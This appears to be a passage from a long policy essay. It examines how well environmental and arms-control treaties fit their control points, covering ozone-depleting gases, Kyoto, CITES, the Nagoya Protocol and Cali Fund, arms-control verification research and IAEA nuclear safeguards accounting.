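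Emissions from the acid plants would also be hard to verify, as they are for HFC-23. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* suggests following the treaty's approach to HFC-23, with the Multilateral Fund paying for the equipment. But the 10,000-tonne gap arose under that approach. Checking reports against atmospheric measurements would be even harder for nitrous oxide, because large emissions from farms and natural soils would hide a discrepancy of a few thousand tonnes from factories. Members would need meters in the chimneys and someone independent to read them.

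Part of this work may also not need a treaty. In August 2025 China published its own plan to control industrial nitrous oxide, according to IGSD's *China Releases Industrial Nitrous Oxide Emissions Control Action Plan* (2025). If other countries with many acid plants do the same, a future amendment might mostly record what they had already decided, though it could still help poorer countries pay for the equipment.

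### Profits, substitutes and money

The theory of fit predicts the order of these results, from HFCs through HFC-23 to nitrous oxide, but so do several other explanations.

One explanation for the treaty's success is that the chemical industry stood to gain from it. Battistoni, in *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation*, argues that the less polluting replacements for CFCs were more profitable for the major producers. CFC production was worth about $2.2 billion in 1987, whereas the oil and gas industry had revenues of about $2.5 trillion in 2019. Battistoni therefore doubts that the treaty can be a model for the climate, since oil companies have no comparable product to switch to.

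Industry profits explain the treaty's record on CFCs and HFCs well. They also explain its record on HFC-23, because nobody makes money by destroying a by-product. In the successful cases, manufacturers were both few and willing to switch, so we can't tell from the treaty's history how much each factor contributed. But profits alone don't explain why governments could verify the cuts. With a poor control point, companies that favoured the treaty would still have had to trust their competitors to comply.

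Cheap substitutes may also explain what the treaty could take on, and they clearly affect how far governments are willing to go. The Kigali Amendment stops at cuts of 80 or 85 per cent partly because some uses of HFCs, such as asthma inhalers, are hard to replace. But a cheap remedy is not enough. Factories have had the technology to destroy HFC-23 for about two decades, and the world still emits 14,000 tonnes of it a year.

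Halon 1301, which puts out fires in aircraft engines and cargo holds, still has no full substitute. Its production for this purpose has ended, but airlines depend on recycled stocks. Experts expect these to run out around 2035, give or take four years, while aircraft now in production will need halon for at least another 50 years. Some members are already discussing the treaty's procedure for exemptions in case new production becomes necessary. The production limit has held for a long time despite the lack of a full substitute, but it may not hold once the stocks run out.

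Money also matters, and the best evidence is the gas HFC-23. World emissions fell from about 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, partly because a Kyoto Protocol scheme paid factories in developing countries to destroy the gas. Emissions rose again as the scheme wound down, reaching 14,500 tonnes in 2014. The factories and technology stayed largely the same, so the payments probably accounted for much of the change.

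However, funding and fit are partly connected. A fund can pay for an incinerator or a new production line because an expert can estimate the cost and check that the equipment exists. An expert would find it much harder to calculate what a farmer loses by using less fertiliser, and to check that the farmer used less.

The next few years may show how much the treaty depends on money. TEAP's initial estimate, in May 2026, was that developing countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November the members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was $965 million. Donors had complained that earlier budgets far exceeded what countries could spend, so the lower figure may be realistic. But if compliance with the HFC schedule weakens while the control point stays the same, funding will look like a larger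 part of the explanation.

### Can a treaty learn to fit?

The explanations so far treat the number of factories, the profits and the substitutes as conditions that existed before the negotiations. Sabel and Victor dispute this in *Fixing the Climate* (2022). They attribute the treaty's success to what they call *experimentalist governance*, in which companies and regulators try out solutions to concrete problems and spread the ones that work. A central authority coordinates the experiments and incorporates the lessons into its guidelines, according to a summary by PlenaMata, a Brazilian news site. On this view, the treaty's members largely created the good fit between the treaty and the chemicals.

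*How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* explains how the ozone treaty may have changed companies' behaviour. Once the firms that made and used the chemicals believed that these would be phased out, they had a strong reason to look for alternatives. When they found none in time, the treaty allowed small amounts for essential uses. These exemptions had time limits, and an impartial technical body reviewed them, so firms couldn't use them to avoid looking for alternatives.

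This partly answers Battistoni. Replacements may have become profitable because the treaty was about to remove CFCs as competition, in which case the industry's interests were a result of the treaty as well as a cause. It also makes problems harder to score in advance, since an analyst in 1987 would have counted fewer substitutes than existed ten years later. Halon 1301 supports the argument because the threat of losing it was weaker. Airlines could always buy recycled halon, and they still have no full replacement.

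Green (2021) objects that experimentalist governance will achieve little on climate change until governments address the conflicts between winners and losers. The same limit is visible within the ozone treaty. TEAP has reported on HFC-23 every year from 2023 to 2026, and each report has made the problem clearer, but none has given anyone the authority to inspect a factory. The members have not reached even that stage with nitrous oxide. Negotiators knew about its effect on ozone in the early 1980s, yet in 2026 a request for information caused a dispute. Learning can help members identify gaps in a regime, but only if they want the information, and they must then agree to act on it.

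Finding a substitute is also different from finding a new control point. The treaty's members learned a great deal about replacing one chemical with another, but nearly all of it concerned manufactured products. Their experience with HFC-23 suggests that these lessons apply poorly even to another gas from the same industry.

Nitrous oxide from farms might still become more manageable. The remedies in the CCAC assessment include slow-release nitrogen fertilisers and additives that slow soil microbes. Companies make and sell both, so governments could in principle require fertiliser makers to use them, much as European governments reached millions of drivers by requiring catalytic converters in new cars. Such a rule would not cover manure, and someone would first have to establish how well the products work on different soils and how they would affect food prices. An assessment like the one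 Lesotho proposed would be a natural place to start.

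## Climate, wildlife and genetic-resource treaties accused of poor fit

The ozone treaty works badly for gases its instruments don't cover. Critics say three other treaties have a similar gap. The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of industrialised countries, while most of the growth in emissions came from other countries. The convention on trade in endangered species controls what crosses borders, but many species are dying out because farmers clear their habitat. The Nagoya Protocol governs access to samples of plants, animals and microbes, but a company may need only the genetic data.

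The rival explanation in each case is that governments didn't want to do very much. Results at the control point can help distinguish the two explanations. If the problem is poor fit, the treaty should achieve something there while the harm continues elsewhere, but if governments have little interest in the aim, results should be poor even there. The test is imperfect, because governments with little interest may choose a control point that misses most of the harm.

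### The models for Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol, signed in 1997, set emission limits for 38 industrialised and formerly communist countries. On average, they had to bring their greenhouse gas emissions about 5 per cent below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. A country that stayed under its limit could sell the difference to another. Countries could also earn credits by paying for cuts in developing countries, which had no limits.

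Prins and Rayner (2007), in *The Wrong Trousers*, argue that this design was doomed because diplomats had assembled it from parts of three earlier models. The ozone treaty, they say, supplied the general convention followed by a protocol with targets and dates. An American programme for trading sulphur permits supplied the idea of an emissions market, and START, the nuclear arms treaty, supplied verified reductions in a countable object. The evidence for START's influence is thinner and consists mainly of the careers of the people involved, such as Al Gore, who had worked on arms control as a senator.

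The table gives the contrast as Prins and Rayner draw it.

| Model | Why the earlier problem was simpler | How climate change differs |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | A few artificial gases, a handful of manufacturers, and substitutes on the way | More gases, above all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels used throughout the economy |
| US sulphur trading | One gas from one activity in one industry, under a single legal system | Many industries, and no court that can effectively hold a government to its promise |
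| START | Two countries, and one technology that both governments controlled directly | More than 160 countries, whose governments don't control most of the sources and want economic growth |

They call the earlier problems "tame", meaning complicated but with a definable end-state. They call climate change "wicked" because people can't define the problem without already having a solution in mind.

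The contrast is convincing on the number of polluters and on substitutes, but less convincing on how easily emissions can be observed. A government can estimate its country's carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from the coal, oil and gas burned there. These fuels also come from a limited number of mines, wells and ports, so a treaty could in principle restrict their supply, much as the ozone treaty restricts the production of chemicals. Governments have never tried this globally, and the obvious reason is that the countries selling the fuel would refuse.

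Some of the failures that Prins and Rayner describe also have more to do with interests than with fit. In the first years of the European carbon market, governments gave their own industries more permits than they needed, and the price fell from over 30 euros a tonne to 20 cents. Prins and Rayner contrast this with the American sulphur programme, which they say auctioned its permits, but the American government also gave nearly all of them away. Its programme differed mainly in setting a total low enough to force cuts.

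Another of their complaints supports the theory of fit, perhaps more than they intended. They object that two-thirds of all payments for credits from developing countries up to 2012 went to burning HFC gases. These payments reduced HFC-23 for a few years, as the ozone treaty's history showed. Investors looking for cheap credits went to a small number of factories with chimneys and largely passed over the millions of diffuse sources that the scheme was also supposed to reach.

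### Victor's argument about strategy

The political scientist David Victor agrees that the ozone treaty was a bad model, but puts more of the blame on strategy. In *Global Warming Gridlock*, Victor (2011) starts from the fact that carbon dioxide stays in the air for a century or longer, so merely stopping its build-up would require cutting world emissions by about half. That means rebuilding energy systems, and even a government that sincerely wants to do this can't know how fast it will manage. Exact, legally binding targets are therefore a poor tool, because an honest government will promise only what it is sure it can achieve.

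Victor also thinks universal talks let governments hide behind the least ambitious among them. Twelve emitters, counting the European Union as one, produced 77 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. He would begin with what these countries are willing and able to do at home.

Victor's later essay, *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation* (2016), adds that regime researchers had warned of these mistakes in the 1990s. Studies of European acid rain policy, for example, had found that binding commitments made governments cautious, while non-binding ones let them aim higher. Victor sees the 2015 Paris Agreement as a great improvement because each country writes its own pledge and renews it every five years. But this design fits the members' incentives rather than the sources of emissions. A pledge that suits a government may still leave its coal plants running,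 and Victor accepts that major cuts will eventually need a much more integrated treaty.

### Was the design to blame?

The economist John Quiggin replied to Prins and Rayner within days. In *Prins and Rayner on Kyoto* (2007), he argues that the difficulties came almost entirely from conflicts among the big emitters: the European Union, the United States, Australia, China and India. The same conflicts would have arisen at a meeting of twenty countries, or even ten, because all of these emitters would still take part. He also accuses American negotiators of encouraging China and India to refuse commitments while using their refusal as a reason to stay out. If he is right, Victor's smaller forum would not have helped much either.

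A second reply is that Kyoto hardly prescribed an instrument. openDemocracy's *Still not time to ditch Kyoto* quotes the policy analyst Clive Bates, who points out that the protocol set the results each country had to achieve and let its government choose the policies. A government could tax petrol, regulate power stations or insulate houses. On this view, members were free to find a good control point for each source, and any failure to do so was their own fault. Nick Mabey, who was at Kyoto, says in the same article that the negotiators knowingly left China and India without limits as a first step.

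Industrialised countries set their own Kyoto targets. Allan, in *Politicization Conflicts in Global Climate Governance*, describes how, in the final hours, they wrote their numbers on paper and handed them to the secretariat, which compiled them without further discussion. In *The “top-down” Kyoto Protocol?*, Depledge (2022) calls the usual description of Kyoto as top-down a caricature and suspects that some people exaggerated its difference from the Paris Agreement to make Paris look better. This history weakens the charge that Kyoto's targets were too rigid for the governments that accepted them and adds to the suspicion that the targets were easy to meet.

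In *Kyoto* (2007), the climate scientist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber accepts many of Prins and Rayner's objections to the Kyoto Protocol, but doubts that scattered local measures would mobilise the large emitters in the decade or two he thinks remain. He wants such local measures alongside a global deal.

### Kyoto's effect on emissions

In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) checked the final figures for 2008 to 2012. Of the 36 countries that took part fully, only nine emitted more than their limit, and all nine made up the difference with credits. Together, the members beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

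Most of this was luck. The limits used 1990 as their baseline, just before heavy industry collapsed in Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours, so these countries had large unused allowances, known as "hot air". Shishlov and colleagues estimate the hot air at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, and the effect of the rules for counting forests and other land use at another 0.4 billion. Together these exceed the whole surplus. They also calculate that full participation by the United States and Canada would have used up only 1 billion tonnes of the surplus, so the targets were loose enough for the group to comply even with both countries' excess emissions.

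*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) estimated the protocol's own effect using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. Countries with falling emissions may be more willing to ratify, so the paper predicted each country's Kyoto commitment from whether it had joined the International Criminal Court. Governments that favor treaties tend to join both, and joining the court should not in itself affect emissions.

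Aichele and Felbermayr found that a Kyoto commitment reduced a country's own emissions by about 7 per cent but left its *carbon footprint* unchanged. The footprint adds the emissions from making a country's imports and subtracts those from making its exports. If a country closes a steelworks and buys the same steel from abroad, its own emissions fall while its footprint stays roughly the same. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points, so they conclude that Kyoto had at best no effect on the world total.

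Barrett's theory predicts this leakage when members can't restrict trade with outsiders. However, the result depends on the assumption about the court. The court's members include most of western Europe, where governments may have pursued greener policies for other reasons. The data also end in 2007, a year before the limits applied.

Other studies have reached different answers about domestic emissions:

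- Nada Maamoun used synthetic comparison countries, as Isaksen did for the air pollution protocols. In an interview published as Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, she puts emissions about 7 per cent below what they would have been.
- Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, used the same general method on the major emitters with binding targets and found very little evidence of any reduction.
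- Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026), in *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, estimate that ratifying countries emitted around 9 per cent less, but find no clear effect of the 2012 Doha Amendment, which extended the protocol to 2020.

The 9 per cent estimate is hard to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues count every country that ratified, including China and the Maldives, which had no emissions limits to meet. Maamoun's result is more relevant, but it conflicts with Almer and Winkler's, which shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of comparison countries. The protocol may have cut its members' emissions by several per cent, but it is doubtful that it cut global emissions.

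Both explanations have some support. One would expect the apparent leakage if the protocol worked at its control point but missed the rest of the problem. But governments also set themselves loose targets at the control point, and their choices account for much of the missing coverage. The countries with limits in the original protocol produced about 59 per cent of world emissions in 1997. By 2010, those that had ratified and stayed in produced only 23 per cent. National limits would have covered American and Chinese power stations just as they covered German ones, if the American and Chinese governments had accepted them. Weak and conflicting interests thus seem to have done more damage than the choice of instrument.

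### Wildlife permits

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora, or CITES, dates from 1973 and has more than 180 members. It lists over 40,000 species, most of them plants, in three appendices.

Appendix I contains species threatened with extinction, such as tigers and gorillas. Members may not trade wild specimens commercially, and a shipment for another purpose, such as research, needs permits from both the exporting and the importing country. Appendix II is by far the longest list and covers species that uncontrolled trade could endanger. A shipment of these species needs an export permit, which the government may issue only if its scientific authority finds that the trade will not harm the species' survival. Appendix III contains species that one country protects at home and wants other countries to help protect.

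Members can add a species to the first two lists by a two-thirds vote, though any member can enter a reservation and keep trading in it. When a country persistently breaks the rules, the members' standing committee can recommend that the others suspend trade with it in listed species.

Controls apply at border crossings, which has the advantage that an official can ask for a document when a crate of parrots comes through. But the official must be able to tell one parrot from another, and smugglers can avoid the official altogether.

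The more basic objection is that most threatened species are not traded across borders. *The ravages of guns, nets and bulldozers* (Maxwell, Fuller and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the threats to 8,688 threatened or near-threatened species. Overuse, which includes logging, fishing and hunting, affected 72 per cent of them, farming affected 62 per cent, and many species faced both. CITES does not apply when farmers fell trees to make fields or villagers hunt antelope to eat.

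Challender and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List can inform CITES trade measures*, found that among species threatened by human use, local and national use endangered four times as many as international trade did. If that ratio also held for the species in the 2016 review, international trade would threaten about one in seven of them (a fifth of 72 per cent). This figure is rough because the two studies covered different sets of species, but it suggests that CITES could stop all harmful international trade without making most threatened species safer.

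The founders of CITES set out to control trade, and other agreements are supposed to protect habitat, so it would be unfair to call CITES a failure on that ground alone. But it does fall short of its own aim. Challender and colleagues identified 2,211 species that international trade probably threatens, and CITES listed only 59 per cent of them. The existing permits would work for many of the other 904, but members haven't listed them because nobody has proposed it, the evidence is too thin or exporting countries object.

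### What a listing achieves

*International environmental agreements and imperfect enforcement* (Heid and Márquez-Ramos, 2023) compared wildlife populations before and after changes in their CITES status. Populations grew after members tightened the trade rules, more so under bans than under permits, and the gains depended on domestic enforcement. This is reasonable evidence that CITES can work where trade is the problem, although members may have tightened other protections for the same animals at the same time.

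The ivory ban shows the limits of regulating only international trade. CITES members moved the African elephant to Appendix I in 1989, after its population had roughly halved in a decade. *The international ban on ivory sales and its effects on elephant poaching in Africa* (Lemieux and Clarke, 2009) found that the continent's total elephant population recovered afterwards, but some countries continued to lose elephants. Many of these countries had an unregulated ivory market, or bordered a country that did, where poachers could sell tusks to local carvers without a permit. Corruption and civil war also contributed to the losses.

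CITES could do little about such markets directly. Its members eventually recommended that countries close domestic ivory markets that contribute to poaching. China closed its legal market at the end of 2017, but the convention did not require it to.

Listing a species can even do harm in the short term. Proposals to ban trade are public, and months pass before a ban takes effect. *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?* (Rivalan et al., 2007) found that legal trade in many species surged in this interval as dealers stocked up.

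Poor fit better explains the decline of wildlife in general, because even determined border enforcement would not stop a farmer from clearing a forest. Border controls are suitable for species that international trade does threaten. Gaps in these controls come mainly from missing listings and weak enforcement, which are signs of limited interest or means.

### From samples to sequences

The Nagoya Protocol, adopted in 2010, deals with a different complaint. Companies from rich countries have long developed drugs, seeds and cosmetics from plants and microbes found in poorer ones, often without paying anything. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognised that countries have sovereign rights over these resources, and the protocol set out a procedure for applying that principle.

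Suppose a cosmetics company wants to study a plant that grows in Madagascar. It first needs the government's consent. The two sides then agree on terms, such as a share of future profits or training for local scientists. The company's home country is supposed to check that the company obtained the plant legally. Madagascar has control at the moment of access, when the company can't get the plant without asking.

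This bargaining power depends on the company needing the plant. Once a laboratory has sequenced the plant's DNA, scientists normally put the sequence in a public database, where anyone can download it for free. Diplomats call such data *digital sequence information*. A second company can find a useful gene in the database, order a synthetic copy and insert it into yeast, which then produces the compound. That company has never handled the plant and has no contract with anyone in Madagascar.

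The Covid-19 pandemic showed that a developer may have little need for the physical material. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine from the sequence within days, without a sample of the virus.

Some countries have extended their own access laws to sequence data, but these are very hard to enforce. A researcher may compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries to design a single enzyme, and nobody can say how much each one contributed. Downloading a file also leaves the original in place, so the country of origin may never notice. A government could forbid the first researcher to publish the sequence, but this would hamper science and would fail whenever the same species also grows across the border.

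On all four questions, access to samples is a worse control point now than it was in 2010. A smaller share of use depends on it, more people can be users, their activity is harder to see, and anyone with an internet connection can get around the rule. As with the North Atlantic trawlers, technology changed while the instrument stayed the same. This is the clearest case among environmental treaties of a regime whose object changed from a material to information.

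### The Cali Fund

In November 2024 the members of the biodiversity convention created the Cali Fund and asked companies that profit from genetic sequence data to pay into it, rather than charging users for access. The suggested rate is 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue. At least half of the money is meant for indigenous peoples and local communities.

This moves the control point from the sample to the company's accounts. A drug maker with revenue of $20 billion would owe $20 million at the 0.1 per cent rate, however many sequences it had used and whichever countries they came from. Nobody has to trace a gene back to a plant. The relevant industries also have fairly few large companies, and auditors already check their revenue. But payment is no longer tied to the particular resource, so governments need a formula for dividing the money.

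The fund has raised almost nothing so far, although the theory of fit implies that it should do much better than the contracts it supplements. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that the fund, which was meant to raise billions, had collected $7,085 by October 2026. EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026) reports that three companies had paid this money since the fund began operating in February 2025. At the 0.1 per cent rate, a single small firm with annual revenue of $7.1 million would owe about the same amount for one year.

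The main reason is that payment is voluntary. A company can use the databases just as freely without paying, so one that contributes takes on a cost that its competitors avoid. The Straits Times notes that few countries give companies any incentive to contribute. The United States, home to many of the largest biotechnology and drug companies, has never joined the convention.

Companies may also doubt what they would get for paying into the fund. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision from the October 2026 biodiversity summit in Yerevan, Armenia, leaves national access laws and existing contracts in force. A company that pays could therefore still face a separate demand from a country whose law covers sequence data.

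The disputes in Yerevan were partly about whether the fund should operate fully yet. In its letter inviting ministers to talks on 28 October, *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the COP17 Presidency asked whether full operation should start immediately, with a review at the next summit, or wait until governments had refined the rules. Ministers also had to consider whether to issue certificates to companies that pay and whether to begin distributing money under a provisional formula.

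The most important question in the letter was whether a company should pay on its total revenue or could choose to count only the products that use sequence data. Under the second option, the fund would lose most of its main advantage over the Nagoya Protocol, because someone would again have to establish which products relied on sequence data, and the company would know far more about this than any official. Still, that option seems fairer to a conglomerate, which may earn most of its money from things unrelated to genetics.

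The summit president's draft did not settle this. It reaffirmed the two rates as indicative, invited views on a system based on products and services, and called for governments and others to give their views on what "direct and indirect use" of the data should mean. It also proposed a working group to make recommendations to the next summit, if funding was available.

Poor fit weakened the Nagoya Protocol, because even a country determined to enforce its contracts has no contract with someone who downloads a file. Most of the Cali Fund's failure so far is due to weak interests. Governments found a control point that suits information much better but did not make payment there compulsory. They could still do so through national law, for example by collecting the contribution together with corporate tax. The countries where the large companies are based would have to accept a charge on their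 own industries, but the new working group would not need to solve any technical problem first.

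## Arms control across 24 weapon technologies

Arms control regimes must choose control points where checking compliance doesn't leave the inspected country too vulnerable, a condition that hardly matters for pollution. A government that lets inspectors into a refrigerant factory risks some embarrassment and a few trade secrets, but letting a rival's inspectors into a missile factory may help that rival win a war.

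### Why governments refuse inspections

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals rarely agree to arm less, even though doing so could save them much of their military spending. Countries spent about 2.2 per cent of the world's output on their militaries in 2016. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each rival fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a government that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go anywhere.

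One explanation for why governments refuse inspections is that inspectors learn more than the treaty requires. An inspector searching a military base for banned missiles also learns how well soldiers guard it and what else is there. A workable treaty needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

In their model, one state can secretly try to build a new weapon. An attempt costs k and succeeds within a given period with probability λ. G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if the other side caught and punished it. The other side can offer a reward worth up to S for compliance. It withdraws the reward if the weapon appears or if it detects a failed attempt, which has probability τ. Leaving out the discount for delay, cheating does not pay when

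[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Suppose λ is 0.2, G is 40, k is 2 and S is 10. The right-hand side is then 6, so τ must be at least 0.5. If spies and satellites can detect half of all attempts, the treaty needs no inspectors. If they detect only 30 per cent, inspectors have to make up the difference, which may mean visiting bases where they would also learn how to defeat the air defences. If the state can't safely accept a detection rate above 40 per cent, there will be no treaty, even though both sides would be better off with one.

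The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a treaty would be possible no matter how strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state could safely accept perfect monitoring.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a laboratory. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Saddam therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out even with no active weapons programmes to hide. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

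Between the world wars, the trade-off affected which weapons governments limited. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could count battleships, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not provide for inspectors. Limits on air forces would have required inspections, since a factory for passenger planes could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, a shortage one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The government worried that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

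Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections on its own territory. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors continuous access to only one missile factory on the Soviet side. A sensor there could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there.

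The sensor only partly explains this success. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect real secrets, so they saw less risk in inspections even though the missiles had not changed.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this trade-off severe. They score each technology on two features rather than dividing technologies into military and "dual-use" ones, a division they don't find useful because almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart.

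*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that no cargo ship needs. The nerve agent sarin, by contrast, is a clear, colourless liquid, and so is ethylene glycol, a common industrial chemical. Vaynman and Volpe consider four things:

- the technology's physical properties;
- whether military and civilian versions need different equipment and production methods;
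- whether armed forces deploy it in recognisable ways;
- how quickly someone could convert a civilian version into a weapon.

When distinguishability is low, a treaty needs closer monitoring.

*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on how many uses the technology has and how much each additional unit costs, since cheap technologies spread further. High integration makes inspections more dangerous for the inspected country. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check for armed drones also learns how many drones the country could build in wartime, and perhaps how to copy its batteries. By contrast, an inspector at a uranium plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

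Vaynman and Volpe score integration separately for the military and the civilian economy, because the two can differ. Armies use artillery in many ways, for example, while its civilian uses are limited to jobs such as setting off avalanches safely. The coder decides which attributes matter most for a technology and gives an overall score of high or low, as the code book has no formula for combining them.

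The dataset covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons since the Industrial Revolution. To avoid missing any technology under treaty control, Vaynman and Volpe checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out components and production methods, such as semiconductors and high-performance computers, because governments had little to gain from limiting them. This choice counts in the study's favour, since including them would have made the theory look stronger. Most would have scored as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and no treaty limits them.

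Five technologies changed so much over time that they appear twice, which makes 29 episodes. The table counts the agreements in each group.

| Type of technology | What the theory expects | Episodes | With a negotiated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | Few obstacles to a treaty | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | Treaties with few or restricted inspections | 16 | 13 (in the other 3, victors imposed limits on defeated countries) |
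| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | Treaties that ban little or inspect closely | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | A "dead zone" with almost no treaties | 5 | 1 |

The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall there too. Eighteen of 24 episodes outside the dead zone produced a negotiated agreement, compared with one of five inside it.

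### Rockets and satellites

The technologies that moved from one group to another are the best evidence for the theory, because they allow a comparison over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its spacecraft, so the United States demanded inspections of both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while the space rockets had become larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

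Coe and Vaynman attribute the same success to better spy satellites. The superpowers had also become more equal in nuclear strength, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. These changes all happened within about ten years, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. To support their own explanation, Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that based its confidence on the growing differences between the two kinds of rocket, not on better cameras.

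Space weapons became harder to control as the technology developed. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit. It did not provide for inspections there, because American officials thought they could recognise an orbiting bomb from the ground. In the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile. One that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armed forces increasingly depended on satellites for navigation and targeting. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American space shuttle to count as a weapon.

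The anti-satellite talks between the United States and the Soviet Union had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, although historians often blame their failure on the decline in relations after it. In June of that year, the two governments had signed SALT II, which limited missiles. In the late 1980s they again reached agreements on missiles, this time with elaborate inspections, but not on anti-satellite weapons. This is close to a like-for-like comparison, since the governments and the years were the same and the technology differed. But Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defences in space gave the United States another reason to avoid limits there.

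### How much the 29 episodes can prove

Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies themselves, knowing which ones had ended up under a treaty. This matters most for chemical technology and modern biotechnology, which both score as hard to distinguish, narrow in military use and wide in civilian use. Despite the identical scores, Vaynman and Volpe put chemical technology among the narrow technologies, where treaties are possible, and biotechnology in the dead zone. They base this on the negotiations, in which military concerns mattered more for chemicals and commercial concerns mattered more for biotechnology.

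That may be a good account of what happened, but nobody could have made the distinction from the scores alone. If both technologies went into the dead zone, it would contain two agreements in six episodes, one of them with some of the most intrusive inspections in any treaty, and the theory would look weaker. If both went into the other group, the dead zone would have no agreements in four episodes, and the theory would look stronger.

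Vaynman and Volpe count the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons without any inspections, as strong support for the theory. The theory predicts that treaties on such technologies will either be narrow or have close inspections, and a prediction that allows for either is easier to fulfil. The dataset also records whether governments reached an agreement, which is a poor measure of how much the agreement achieved. The interwar naval treaties count as support for the theory, and Coe and Vaynman credit them with restraining the construction of large warships for over a decade, but governments continued to arm in other ways.

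With so few cases, other causes could easily produce a similar pattern. Vaynman and Volpe assume that everything else is equal, and accept that the balance of power and domestic politics also matter. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their shared dominance of world politics. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) accepts that verification is a real technical challenge but thinks the reasons adversaries negotiate at all come first. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, goes further and ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals.

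This last objection exposes a weakness in the measure of integration. A technology that armed forces use everywhere gives inspectors much to see, but it is also hard to give up. Governments may refuse to limit cyber weapons just because they find them useful. Usefulness can't be the whole explanation, though, because governments have at some point limited aircraft, artillery and warships, which are also extremely useful. Those limits were often modest, such as a ceiling on numbers in one region.

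Three treaties show in more detail what technology and politics each contribute.

### Nuclear safeguards

Most nuclear power stations run on uranium in which 3 to 5 per cent of the atoms are uranium-235, the type that splits easily. The plant that enriches uranium to this level can also enrich it further, until it is suitable for a bomb. Reactors also produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs. Military uses of nuclear technology are therefore hard to distinguish from civilian ones, but the technology has only a few uses, and most of it is kept at separate, guarded sites.

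The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows its members to enrich uranium and separate plutonium. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The inspectors work rather like auditors in a warehouse. They take the opening stock, add what has arrived and subtract what has left, then compare the result with what they can measure:

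material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If measurements find 517 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The cause might be theft, residue in the pipes or measurement error.

The IAEA uses the *significant quantity* to decide how large a discrepancy matters. Its safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the material is highly enriched (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) and 75 kg of uranium-235 if it is below that level.

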